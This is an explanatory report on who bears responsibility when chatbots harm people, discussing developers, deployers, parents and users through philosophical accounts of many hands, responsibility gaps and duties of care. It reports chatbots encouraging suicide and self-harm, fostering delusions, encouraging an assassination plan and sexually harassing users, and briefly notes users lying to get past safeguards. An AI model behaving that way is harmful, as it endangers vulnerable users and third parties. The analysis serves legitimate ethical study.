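# Who Is Responsible When a Chatbot Causes Harm: Developers, Deployers, Parents and Users

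## The parties to a chatbot harm and the meanings of "responsible"

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to produce a plausible reply to whatever a person types. People use them to draft letters and fix code, and also to talk about being lonely, ill or frightened. Some companies design and sell companion chatbots, which are meant for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship with the user, such as a friendship or romance.

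Researchers, journalists and bereaved families have linked chatbot conversations to suicides, delusions and acts of violence, and some of the families have gone to court. Each case involves several people and companies who could have acted differently. One company trained the model, that company or perhaps another released it to the public, and a user typed the messages. If the user was a child, they usually lived with parents. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, observes that when people rely on such systems for advice, it can become unclear how to attribute responsibility among developers, deployers and end users. This is partly because facts are in doubt, such as who knew what, but also largely because "responsible" has several meanings. Someone who holds a company responsible for a death may mean that its product caused the death, that its managers deserve blame, or that it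 should pay the family, and evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another.

### Who decides what

The developer is the company that trains the underlying model. It chooses the training text and the objective, which is the quantity that training increases or decreases. It then adjusts the model's behaviour using human ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. These choices heavily influence whether the model tends to change course or go along when a user mentions suicide. The developer does not pick the words of any particular reply. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose maker chose how to weight it but not which face came up.

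The deployer is the company that offers the chatbot to the public. It decides the chatbot's persona by writing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It also decides who may sign up, how to check their age, what the chatbot retains between conversations, whether software monitors conversations for signs of danger, and what happens when that software finds some. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, asked about decisions like these in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they develop and approve characters, make money from engagement, and test and monitor for harm before and after launch, and what they do to limit children's use.

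Even a routine engineering choice at this level can shift responsibility. Hilbert imagines a chatbot whose designer cut its memory between turns, so that nothing connected a prompt about a school shooting with later searches for a particular school's map and for local gun shops. Hilbert argues that responsibility then shifts away from the model's developer and towards the company that designed the chat product.

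Often the same company develops the model and deploys the chatbot. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT, and Google does the same with Gemini. A company that fills both roles has made both sets of decisions and can't blame a supplier. According to the list of definitions from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, the EU AI Act's term "downstream provider" covers a firm that integrates a model into a system, whether the model is its own or someone else's. The Act uses the word "deployer" differently from this report. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a school that buys a tutoring bot, while the firm that launches a chatbot under its own name is a "provider".

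*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how knowledge of risks stays with individual firms in the supply chain, probably because of commercial confidentiality, and how a risk may arise only from the combination of what several firms built. For example, a model might steer distressed users towards help during the developer's tests but stop doing so when the deployer gives it an endlessly devoted persona, and neither firm would find this out by checking only its own part.

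Where the user is a child, a parent decides whether the child has a phone and an account, how closely to supervise, and whether to turn on any controls the app offers. Hilbert's account of the chain from training to use does not treat parents as a separate party. It mentions guardians only briefly, as people who might consent on a minor's behalf after judging whether the minor is ready for the risk. Many parents are poorly placed to make that judgement. Parents are often unaware that their children use companion chatbots, according to *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), and companies largely leave them out of design decisions. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares posts about AI companions in Reddit forums for parents and for teenagers. Teenagers mentioned emotional support or companionship as a benefit in 27% of their posts, and parents in 5% of theirs. Some of that gap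 is probably due to age, because a number of the parents were writing about small children, but parents who think the app is a toy will not supervise it as something their child confides in.

The user decides what to type, how long to continue and what to do afterwards. These decisions include lying about one's age or using a made-up story to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Knowing that a chatbot is a machine may not make it easy to close the app. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had labelled as probably written by teenagers, and found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation or grief. The study's keyword search favoured posts about attachment and distress, so it is evidence that this happens but can't show how often.

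When the user is an adult, no one fills the parent's role. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 adults with long-running AI companions and concluded that the party with less control bears more of the responsibility: the platform can alter or withdraw the companion when it likes, and the users deal with the consequences. Eom and colleagues recruited on forums for people who have such companions, so the interviews are a good guide to how committed users see the arrangement but a weaker guide to how other users do.

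The person harmed may also be someone other than the user. A user with a delusion about his neighbour may attack the neighbour, who never accepted any terms of service and had no settings to adjust. The user may then be a wrongdoer and perhaps also a victim. If the user is a child, the parent's role shifts from protecting the child to protecting other people from the child.

The chatbot itself is not among the parties listed. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, accept that an AI system can cause harm and can have tasks, but they hold that it cannot bear moral or legal responsibility because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion because they think AI systems lack consciousness or understanding. So "the AI did it" can be true as a statement about what caused the harm,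 but anyone inquiring into fault has to examine the people and institutions behind the system.

### Five meanings of one word

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain, reprinted in Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, to show how many meanings the word "responsible" can have. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts found him responsible in both criminal and civil proceedings. Hart drew four senses of the word from the story: role, cause, liability and mental capacity. Chatbot cases call for a slightly different list, because capacity matters in them mostly as a condition of blame and because Hart's list leaves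 out explanation, which victims' families often badly want.

Porter and colleagues hold that a party is *causally responsible* for a harm if it was a cause, even if it was not the only cause or the most important one. An act or omission counts as a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm, and the set would not have been enough without it. A driver who has a heart attack and rolls through a stop sign is causally responsible for the crash, though nobody would blame her for it.

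*Blameworthiness.* If a night guard at a bank forgets to check a door and a burglar walks in, the guard is to blame on Johnson's account because the guard had a job to do, was able to do it, and let the burglar in by not doing it. If any of these conditions is missing, the blame weakens or disappears. A young child, or an adult experiencing psychosis, may lack the capacity. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion may have had no reason to expect it. For a company, the corresponding questions are what it controlled and what it knew or could have found out by testing.

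Being responsible can mean *having to answer for what happened*. An airline owes investigators an account of a crash even if its pilots and mechanics did everything right. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish this from culpability and point out that people often ask each other why-questions without accusing anyone. For public bodies, they adopt a stricter definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and perhaps impose consequences. Chatbot companies are private, but a court or regulator can play much the same role. Someone inside the company still has to give the answers. Balsillie Papers' *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) reports a December 2025 search of the OpenAI, Google,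 xAI and DeepSeek websites, which found no one named at staff, management or board level as accountable for responsible AI. The companies may well have such people, but an outsider with a complaint could not have learned from those sites who they were.

*Legal liability.* A manufacturer may have to compensate a customer for a defective product even if it took every possible care. Johnson describes this "strict" liability as falling on someone with no causal connection to the event. That goes further than the example, because the manufacturer did make the product. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of liability, which fits product cases better. Vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for a wrong that an employee committed, is usually the closest the law comes to making people pay for what they did not do. A company can also be to blame without being liable,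 if it treats its users badly but breaches no legal duty.

A *prospective duty* exists before anything has gone wrong and does not depend on a finding of fault. Parents of young children, for example, must make sure the children actually get fed, and trying is not enough, as Adams (2014) puts it in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*. If a chatbot injures someone through a defect that no reasonable test would have caught, the deployer may deserve no blame, but it must still repair the defect before someone else is injured. Porter and colleagues want such duties to be clear, suited to the context, achievable for the person who bears them and compatible with that person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. A rule that parents must read every message a teenager exchanges with a chatbot would probably also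 be unachievable, and it would conflict with whatever privacy parents owe an adolescent.

People often confuse these meanings, and the confusion does harm. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England has advised patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause" because of its strong association with blame and liability. Yet nobody can prevent the next accident without knowing what caused the last one. The confusion can also put too much blame on one person. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver carried criminal liability. The driver had been negligent, but there were also well-documented engineering failures. Researchers call someone in the driver's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. When a child has a chatbot on their phone, the child and the parents are in that position.

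### An invented case

The following invented case is simpler than any real one so that its facts can stay fixed while the arguments about them change.

A 15-year-old who has been in distress for weeks talks every night to a companion app. The teenager gave a false age at sign-up, and the app accepted it. One firm, the deployer, built the app on a model owned by another, the developer. One night the teenager writes about self-harm. The model's replies encourage it, when they should have directed the teenager to help. The deployer's monitoring software detects the distress but sends no alert. The app can notify a family member, whatever age the user has given, but the parent has never turned notifications on and would have missed an alert. The teenager is injured but survives.

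The missing alert is a difficult case for what lawyers call the but-for test, which counts an omission as a cause only if the injury would not have happened without it. Suppose that a parent who saw an alert would have stepped in. Sending one would not have prevented the injury, because the parent had notifications turned off, and turning them on would not have prevented it either, because the deployer sent no alert. Under the but-for test, then, neither omission was a cause, although together they left the teenager alone with the app. The test that Porter and colleagues use gives a better result. It counts each omission as a cause because each was enough, given everything else that night, to keep the parent away.

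That settles little about the rest. The teenager lied about their age and typed the messages, but was 15 and in distress, which reduces any blame even if it does not remove it. How much blame the developer deserves depends on whether it tested its model with care or had known about replies like these for months, and the facts given don't show which. A court could order the deployer to pay without finding that anyone there behaved badly. Both firms could owe the family an account of that night's conversation, even if it shows they did nothing wrong. The parent may deserve no blame for leaving a setting at its default, but now has a reason to change it.

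The parties and their roles depend on the details of the case. If the user is 35, no parent is involved and the false age no longer matters. If the injured person is a classmate, the teenager has harmed someone who had no say in what happened. The case described here has four parties and one injured child, and it raises two practical questions. What should each party have done before that night? And who should now pay, who should explain, and who should change what they do?

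## Philosophical argument: many hands and collective responsibility

Two of the four parties in the invented case are companies, and many people contributed to each company's part in that night. At the deployer, one team wrote the companion's persona, another built the monitoring software, and a product manager decided what would happen when the software detected distress. Some of them may have left the company before the teenager signed up. None of them wanted anyone to get hurt, and each can point to a colleague whose work contributed more directly to the injury.

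The political theorist Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He held that each official is responsible for his or her own contribution if it was a cause of the outcome and the official did not act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance.

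Employees can offer the excuse that if they hadn't done it, someone else would have. This is often true, because organisations can replace people. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that if the excuse worked for one person, it would work for every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. If a deployer sent no alert because an engineer had switched alerts off to reduce complaints, the engineer is responsible for that even if a colleague would have done the same. Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly. Nobody could name the employee who caused "the harm that companion apps do to teenagers", but the deployer's records would probably show who decided that detected distress would trigger no message.

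Thompson admits that this has limits. Even after investigators have given each employee the blame they deserve, the total can seem small beside the harm. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, mentions the Exxon Valdez oil spill as a case that philosophers use, in which some individuals were responsible but their shares do not seem to add up to the damage, and people still want someone to be punished or apologise. In the invented case, the faults may be only a rushed test and an unsent message, while the result is an injured child. This mismatch does not necessarily mean that a culprit is missing. A driver who glances at a phone can kill a pedestrian, and the fault is small compared with the death even though nobody else contributed to it.

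Thompson's remedy is for a company to appoint named overseers in advance. They would watch how its parts work together and change them where necessary, and if they neglected this job, everyone would know whom to blame. At the deployer, an overseer would check every step from the detection of distress to the alert on a parent's phone. Overseers must be independent and also know the organisation well, and Thompson concedes that these requirements conflict, because much of that knowledge comes from friendly insiders. He thinks individual errors still need to be examined. He criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for declining to judge individuals, because a report without such judgements gives later decision-makers poor guidance.

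Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that joint action leaves a shortfall of individual responsibility. In later work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where no one involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the invented case looks fragmented, since the developer's staff may be responsible for the model's replies and the deployer's staff for the silence that followed. Dealing with this requires access to both companies' records but no new theory of blame.

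### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done by computers: many hands, "bugs", blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues including Nissenbaum, revisits these barriers for machine learning.

Many hands make responsibility hard to assign in computing partly because the decision that mattered is often far removed from the events closest to the harm. On the night of the injury, the closest events are the teenager's message and the model's reply, but the decision that mattered may be one a product manager made about alerts a year earlier. Companies also build on general-purpose models that other companies trained, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that a model's maker may be partly to blame if it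 left the model's intended use vague. They regard tracing these contributions as a solvable technical challenge. That seems right for the invented case, provided both firms kept records of which model version, persona and alert rule were running.

Programmers have long treated bugs as a natural hazard of software for which no one is to blame. Machine learning makes this excuse more believable, because some error is built into a statistical method. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is right 94% of the time, whose engineers can describe every missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. The chatbot's developer could say something similar about the encouraging reply. But suppose its tests had shown one bad response per 10,000 conversations about self-harm, and the model held two million such conversations a year. The developer could then expect about 200 bad conversations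 a year, though not which ones, and someone decided that this was good enough for release. That decision might have been reasonable if the alternative was a model that refused to talk to distressed people at all. The missing alert is harder to excuse, because the software had already detected the distress and sending a message to a phone is ordinary programming.

Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that language models make this mistake easier to make. The people who wrote the training text, ranked the model's answers, drafted its written principles and set the thresholds in its safety tests are all hidden behind a single product, and when it fails, others say that the model "went rogue". Singhal mainly discusses the safety policies of the largest AI companies, but one of his points applies directly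 to companion apps. In most institutions, several people review an important judgement and can catch each other's mistakes. A flaw in a model, however, reaches every app that uses the model unless a deployer catches it, so teenagers on other apps may have received the same encouragement that night.

A company can also blame the user. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which has blamed drivers for accidents involving its Autopilot feature. In the invented case, the deployer would surely point out that the teenager lied about their age, even though the deployer built the sign-up page that accepted the lie. With chatbots, blaming the user is probably a bigger danger than blaming the machine, because a transcript includes everything the user typed but nothing from the meetings where the company chose its safeguards.

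Nissenbaum uses the term *ownership without liability* to describe how software firms claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming liability for harm in licences that users click through. The deployer owns the app and has probably written terms that put the risk on the user. Such terms may affect who pays without changing who wrote the persona. Cooper and colleagues add that firms turn away independent auditors by citing trade secrets. The family might therefore never learn whether the developer tested its model carefully.

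### When nobody could have predicted the machine

Nissenbaum's barriers make responsible people hard to identify. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines that learn from experience, there is no responsible person to identify. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what such a machine will do, he reasoned, it is unjust to hold either of them responsible. Society must then give up these machines or accept what he called a responsibility gap.

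The responsibility gap that Matthias describes is a different problem from many hands. A hundred clerks using only paper forms can ruin someone's life, and no one may be able to work out which clerk was at fault. If one hobbyist trains and runs a chatbot alone, there may still be a gap in Matthias's sense when the chatbot does something nobody could have foreseen. More transparency would help identify the clerk at fault, but it would not resolve the hobbyist's case.

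Daniel Tigard replied to Matthias in 2021 that there is no such gap, because people hold each other responsible in several ways, and when one does not fit a case, another usually does. Peter Königs replied in 2022 that it is unclear when such gaps arise and why anyone should worry about them if they do.

The claim that responsibility gaps are rare is fairly convincing for chatbots. Thompson's standard for executives is that they should have known that mistakes of the kind that occurred were probable. Any maker of a companion chatbot should expect mistakes such as encouraging self-harm, even if nobody at the developer could have predicted the exact words that the teenager read. A real gap is more likely when a harm is new. When users first developed delusions during very long conversations, a company might honestly have said that it had not imagined this. After the first few reports, it could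 no longer say so, because it could study the conversations and change the product.

Whether a gap in blame is harmless depends on what else is in place. It need not make a company less careful if the company must pay for every injury, even when nobody there deserves blame. But payment does not give the family an explanation, and if no court or regulator can require one from a blameless company, the family receives only money.

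*Responsibility gap* may also be too broad a term. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* proposes replacing it with two narrower ones: an epistemic gap, where it is difficult to identify who is to blame, and a control misalignment, where control is not where it should be. The invented case has an example of each. Outsiders cannot tell whether the developer deserves blame, because they do not know what its tests found. The parent, whom many people would expect to supervise, controls one notification setting in an app they may never have opened. Opening the developer's files would help with the first problem, but the deployer would have to redesign the app to give the parent more control.

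### Companies as agents

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* reports that Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors define the problem more strictly than Thompson did. In their 2015 book, it occurs when a collective can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but no individual in it can. They work out a separate version for each of five senses of responsibility, so a company may have the problem with blame but not with liability. Their definition only makes sense if a collective can be responsible in its own right, which many people doubt.

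Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation has intentions of its own and is a moral agent. He pointed out that a corporation has an organisation chart and rules that determine when something its employees do counts as a corporate decision. When employees follow these rules, their separate acts add up to an act of the corporation. The corporation's reasons for the act lie in its policies and goals, and may differ from the private reasons of everyone who took part. One employee may have voted for a launch to please a manager and another to get home early, while the company launched to enter a market. On French's account, a crowd is not a moral agent because it has no such rules for making decisions.

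Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), added an argument about voting. Suppose a deployer's rules allow a companion app to be released only if its age check, its replies to users in crisis and its alerts are all good enough. A three-member committee votes on each requirement, and those votes determine whether the app is released.

| | Age check good enough? | Crisis replies good enough? | Alerts good enough? | Ready for release? |
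|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The committee releases the app even though every member thinks it is not ready. The committee's judgement follows from its members' votes, but no member shares it. List and Pettit argue that an organisation of this kind is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can form a judgement about what is at stake, and has enough control to act on that judgement.

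Pettit went further and described a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees consider this conclusion, among others, too quick, and the committee example shows why one might agree. Any of the three members could have said that the app was not ready, and would have learned that the other two thought so too. Whoever chose the voting procedure could have added a final vote on the release itself. The example is good evidence that a company can hold a view that none of its staff holds, but it does little to show that the staff are innocent.

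The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes an old worry about all such theories, that holding a group responsible may be unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm. A fine on the deployer may lead to a receptionist losing her job. Thompson is impatient with the debate about agency for a similar reason, because the state can fine or condemn an organisation whether or not it is a moral agent, and individuals will feel the effects either way. That is true of fines, but whether the company is an agent does matter for blame. Suppose the monitoring team knew how often the software detected children in distress, the product team knew that no alerts went out, and nobody knew both. Then no employee knew that the company was detecting distressed children and alerting no one. If the company is an agent with its own ways of gathering information, it still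 makes sense to blame it for failing to put the two facts together.

Most developers and deployers have boards, written policies and procedures for approving a launch, so they plausibly qualify as group agents. Some deployers are too small to qualify, since one person can rent access to a model and release an app. In that case, that person can be held responsible as an individual.

### The chain as a group

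The developer, deployer, parent and teenager together do not form a group agent, because they have no meetings, votes or shared policy. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe actors who are connected by flows of data and depend on what others do, though they may never have decided to work together. An actor can generally see the firms it deals with directly and perhaps the firms that those deal with. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of this view the "accountability horizon". The developer may never see the companion's persona, the deployer usually has little information about how the developer trained and tested the model, and the parent sees only an icon on a phone.

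Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even strangers can sometimes be responsible as a group. One of her examples is a handful of subway passengers who watch one passenger attack another, though together they could easily stop it. Held thought that if any reasonable person could see what they ought to do, the passengers can be blamed collectively for not doing it. If it is unclear what to do, they can still be blamed for failing to form a group that could decide. Van de Poel and colleagues have a similar category, the "occasional collection", which is a group that has no common aim but can reasonably be expected to organise to prevent harm. They do not limit it to emergencies, since they apply it to a manure-processing plant in the Netherlands that involved farmers, agricultural organisations, a ministry and the European Community.

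Held's argument applies to only some of the four parties in the invented case. Her passengers share a carriage, can see the attack and can speak to one another. The parent did not know anything was wrong and had no way to contact an engineer at the developer. The teenager was the one in danger, and it would be perverse to blame a distressed 15-year-old for not organising a rescue.

The argument does fit the two companies. They have a contract, and they could have agreed on who would test the model once it had the companion's persona. The argument also fits the industry. A teenager turned away by one app can install another within minutes, so a company that checks ages strictly may lose users to its rivals without protecting many children. When each firm can see this and none proposes a common standard, we can blame them much as Held blames the passengers. Competition law restricts what rivals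 may agree on, which could excuse some delay but hardly excuses never raising the subject.

*What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* contains an objection to views like Held's. If one passenger does try to organise the others and they ignore him, he is not to blame, and so he no longer belongs to the group that failed to act. The group then consists only of people who are each individually to blame, and the collective has no responsibility beyond theirs. The objection seems sound, but it makes little difference in the case of chatbots. "The industry is to blame" becomes a claim about each company that could have proposed or joined a common standard and did not, which is easier to check.

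In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that intentionally taking part in a collective act is enough to make an individual accountable, even if that person's own part changed nothing. He rejects the common assumption that people are accountable only for the difference they personally make. His main counterexample is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single airman made a noticeable difference. Kutz holds each airman accountable because each intentionally did his part in the joint attack.

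Kutz's principle applies most clearly to the deployer's own staff. A designer who worked on making the companion harder to leave took part in a common project, and is complicit even if this teenager never used that feature. The principle applies less clearly to the developer. According to Cobbe and colleagues, companies that rent out AI models make few if any checks on who their customers are or what they intend, and charge by use. A developer that operates this way takes part in little more than the sale of computing. But if its engineers helped tune the model for romantic role-play, they took part in the companion business. The parent who bought the phone is not complicit on Kutz's account, because they never joined that project.

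### Whether companies create many hands on purpose

Cobbe and colleagues doubt that the many hands are entirely an accident of how firms build software. They argue that the large providers arrange their supply chains to keep control and revenue while reducing their legal accountability. The providers offer small customers standard contracts, reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at will, and disclaim responsibility for what happens when people use it. They also send work such as data labelling to contractors in countries where labour and privacy laws are weaker.

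Cobbe and colleagues stop short of claiming that firms deliberately spread the work across many hands so that nobody can be blamed for a harm. Their evidence concerns contracts and business structure, which is not evidence of motive. They also describe an innocent reason for much of the division of labour, which is that few companies can afford to train an advanced model, so small deployers have to rent one. Internal documents would be better evidence of motive, such as a memo proposing to move a risky companion app into a separate company with no assets. If a firm did arrange its affairs to avoid knowing about harm, Thompson would not accept its ignorance as an excuse, because he excuses ignorance only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent.

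Firms can also neglect the system as a whole unintentionally. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how, when a system consists of separate modules, each actor may take responsibility only for the components it directly controls and ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. The deployer's monitoring team may have considered its job done once the software detected distress, and seen the alert as someone else's responsibility.

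Recent proposals therefore try to divide responsibility across the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends allocating it according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. In the invented case, the deployer ranks high on all four. The parent could in principle have prevented a good deal of the harm but knew almost nothing, so a rule based only on capacity would treat the parent too harshly. Giving each party a numerical share goes further and requires a formal model.

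Somebody also has to allocate responsibility. Inside a company, a board can appoint Thompson's overseers. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* points out, in a discussion of automated cars, that this is much harder when the key people do not belong to one large organisation, because no hierarchy connects them. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* argues that, under certain conditions, institutions should assign responsibility to individuals, and that a person is responsible when an institution has assigned it fairly. For chatbots, the institution would have to be outside the chain, such as a legislature or regulator. It could require the developer to tell its customers how the model behaves with users in crisis, and the deployer to make sure somebody receives an alert. It could then fairly expect a parent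 who receives one to act on it.

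## Philosophical argument: blame for past harm

A regulator can assign duties for the future, but that doesn't settle who deserves blame for past harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions. The person must have contributed to the outcome and had some control over it, been able to consider the likely consequences, and acted freely.

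The knowledge condition is the hardest to apply to chatbots. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses what he takes to be a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John seems to have an excuse unless he ignored a warning sign above the button. In that case, his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers think it does not fully excuse him. They disagree about how specific his foresight had to be. Some say he must have expected this kind of injury, while others say it is enough that he expected someone to get hurt.

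Michael Zimmerman defends a much stricter view, that a person who does wrong without realising it is to blame only if the ignorance goes back to an earlier choice that the person knew was wrong. On this view, a product manager who never wondered what would happen after the software detected distress might be blameless. Critics reply that a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food is surely to blame. They add that the strict view would let people escape blame by not thinking about what they do. That objection seems especially strong for companies, where a manager can often arrange not to hear about a problem.

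In the invented case, the deployer meets all the conditions. It wrote the persona, accepted the false age and chose how its software would respond to distress, which the software did detect. The parent had notifications turned off, but that doesn't excuse the deployer, because it sent none. The developer contributed through the model's reply and controlled how the model was trained, but it is unclear what it knew. If it tested only short conversations because long ones were expensive to test, it is in much the same position as John with the warning sign. The parent's omission was also a cause, but the parent had little control that night and almost no knowledge. The teenager knew the age was false but had no reason to think the lie could lead to an injury.

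### Novels, video games and chatbots

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) make the fullest philosophical argument for blaming companies in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*. They begin by asking why anyone would act on the words of something they know is a computer program. Their examples are a Belgian man and an American teenager who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots, and another man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II, a plan his AI companion had encouraged.

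Their answer draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who in 1990 compared fiction to children's games of make-believe. In a game of doctors, a cup can serve as a stethoscope. A novel is a similar prop because it tells readers what to imagine. People who watch a film about snakes feel afraid without believing a snake is in the room. Voinea and colleagues think chatbot users usually do something similar. One woman who had set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend did not believe he was real, but said his effects on her life were. Fiction can also do harm. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men.

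If Goethe was not to blame for those deaths, chatbot companies may not be to blame for the recent ones. Voinea and colleagues test this argument by comparing three kinds of fiction on four dimensions.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control | Complete before publication, almost none afterwards | Sets the rules and story, and can update them | Sets the persona and limits, cannot fix each reply, can monitor and update |
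| Nature of the fiction | Fixed | Partly fixed | Adapts to each user |
| User's engagement | Reads and interprets | Makes choices within the rules | Helps to create the story |
| Structure of the experience | Separate sittings with natural stopping points | Varies, but most games have clear entry and exit points | Can continue all day, alongside other activities |

Voinea and colleagues argue that chatbot companies do not bear less responsibility than novelists or game developers just because they have less control over the content of the fiction. They start from a modest duty of care, which requires people to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee would contribute to harm. Goethe could not watch his readers or change the copies they had bought. Game developers can do some of this. Riot Games, for example, built a system that detects abusive behaviour in *League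 of Legends* and intervenes automatically. A chatbot company can examine individual conversations, intervene during them and change the product for everyone, as the maker of the companion app Replika did when it reduced erotic role-play after its chatbots had sexually harassed users.

A company can therefore act against the kinds of harm it should expect, even though it can't predict the chatbot's exact words. This step in the argument is convincing.

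The second part of the argument is about design. A novel has chapters and a cover, which remind readers that they are reading a story. A companion chatbot looks like an ordinary messaging app, remembers earlier conversations and flatters the user, and it may tell a user who skipped a day that it missed them. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction, because the design weakens the barrier between the story and real life. They think most users can probably still keep the two apart, but that children, teenagers and people with insecure attachments are more likely to confuse them. A company that designs a product this way can't claim that the confusion was unforeseeable.

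They presume that companies make their fiction leaky for commercial reasons. That is plausible, but many of these features also have innocent uses. For example, a tutoring bot teaches better if it remembers its pupil from one day to the next. The case for blame is therefore stronger if a company had signs that a feature was hurting people and kept it because it held users' attention.

The comparison with fiction also fits some users badly. A man who sincerely believes that his chatbot is a conscious being sending him on a mission is not playing make-believe. The duty of care would still apply if chatbots were not fiction, because it depends only on what a company can foresee and control.

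### What companies should have done

Voinea and colleagues derive many measures from this duty. When designing the product, companies should remind users that the character is fictional, show them how long they have been talking, and consider limiting the chatbot's memory, its use of first-person language and the hours that minors can spend on it. During development, they should try to provoke harmful replies and fix the problems they find. After release, they should monitor conversations, update the product when new dangers appear and let outsiders audit it.

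In the invented case, the list counts against both companies. The developer might well have found its problem if it had deliberately tried to get the chatbot to encourage self-harm. The deployer did monitor, and Voinea and colleagues hold that a company that monitors is obliged to act on what it finds.

Voinea and colleagues think that if a companion keeps producing grave harms in foreseeable situations despite serious efforts to fix it, the company may have to delay its release, restrict it to tightly controlled settings or, as a last resort, take it off the market. They do not ask for zero risk, and the decision depends on the companion's benefits and on whether safer alternatives exist. A company that knew its app was still dangerous and could have stopped offering it therefore can't escape blame with the common excuse that it did everything possible to make the app safe. But withdrawal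 would also hurt lonely users who had come to depend on the companion, and it might put some of them in danger.

### Does the ability to monitor create a duty to monitor?

A landlord could put microphones in every flat and would probably overhear some domestic violence. It doesn't follow that the landlord is to blame for violence that went unheard. Voinea and colleagues move rather quickly from companies' ability to monitor to a duty to do so, and they don't discuss the loss of privacy.

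*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives a reason why chatbot companies might differ from landlords. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who exercises judgement over another person's important interests and must put those interests first. Lange argues that a company takes on this role when it designs an assistant to present itself as acting for the user and invites the user to rely on it over a long period. One resulting duty is to know about harms that build up slowly. A user who reads their own conversation one reply at a time is unlikely to notice that it has drifted over several months, but the company can see the same drift across many users. In Lange's view, a company that could detect such a pattern but doesn't has failed in its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

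Lange admits that this duty gives a company more power over its users, because the company must watch them more closely. Lange's main proposed remedy is to monitor whole populations of users, with outside reviewers checking any claim that monitoring would be too expensive. A deployer could then learn that its persona worsens teenagers' distress without anyone identifying the teenagers. But population monitoring wouldn't have brought help to an individual teenager on a particular night, because that requires software to examine individual conversations and somebody to act on the result.

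Mistakes are then unavoidable. Suppose an app has a million users, 1,000 of whom are in danger, and its software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 people who are in danger and 9,990 who are not, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. Showing a helpline number to everyone flagged would do little harm, but sending the police to their homes would be terrible.

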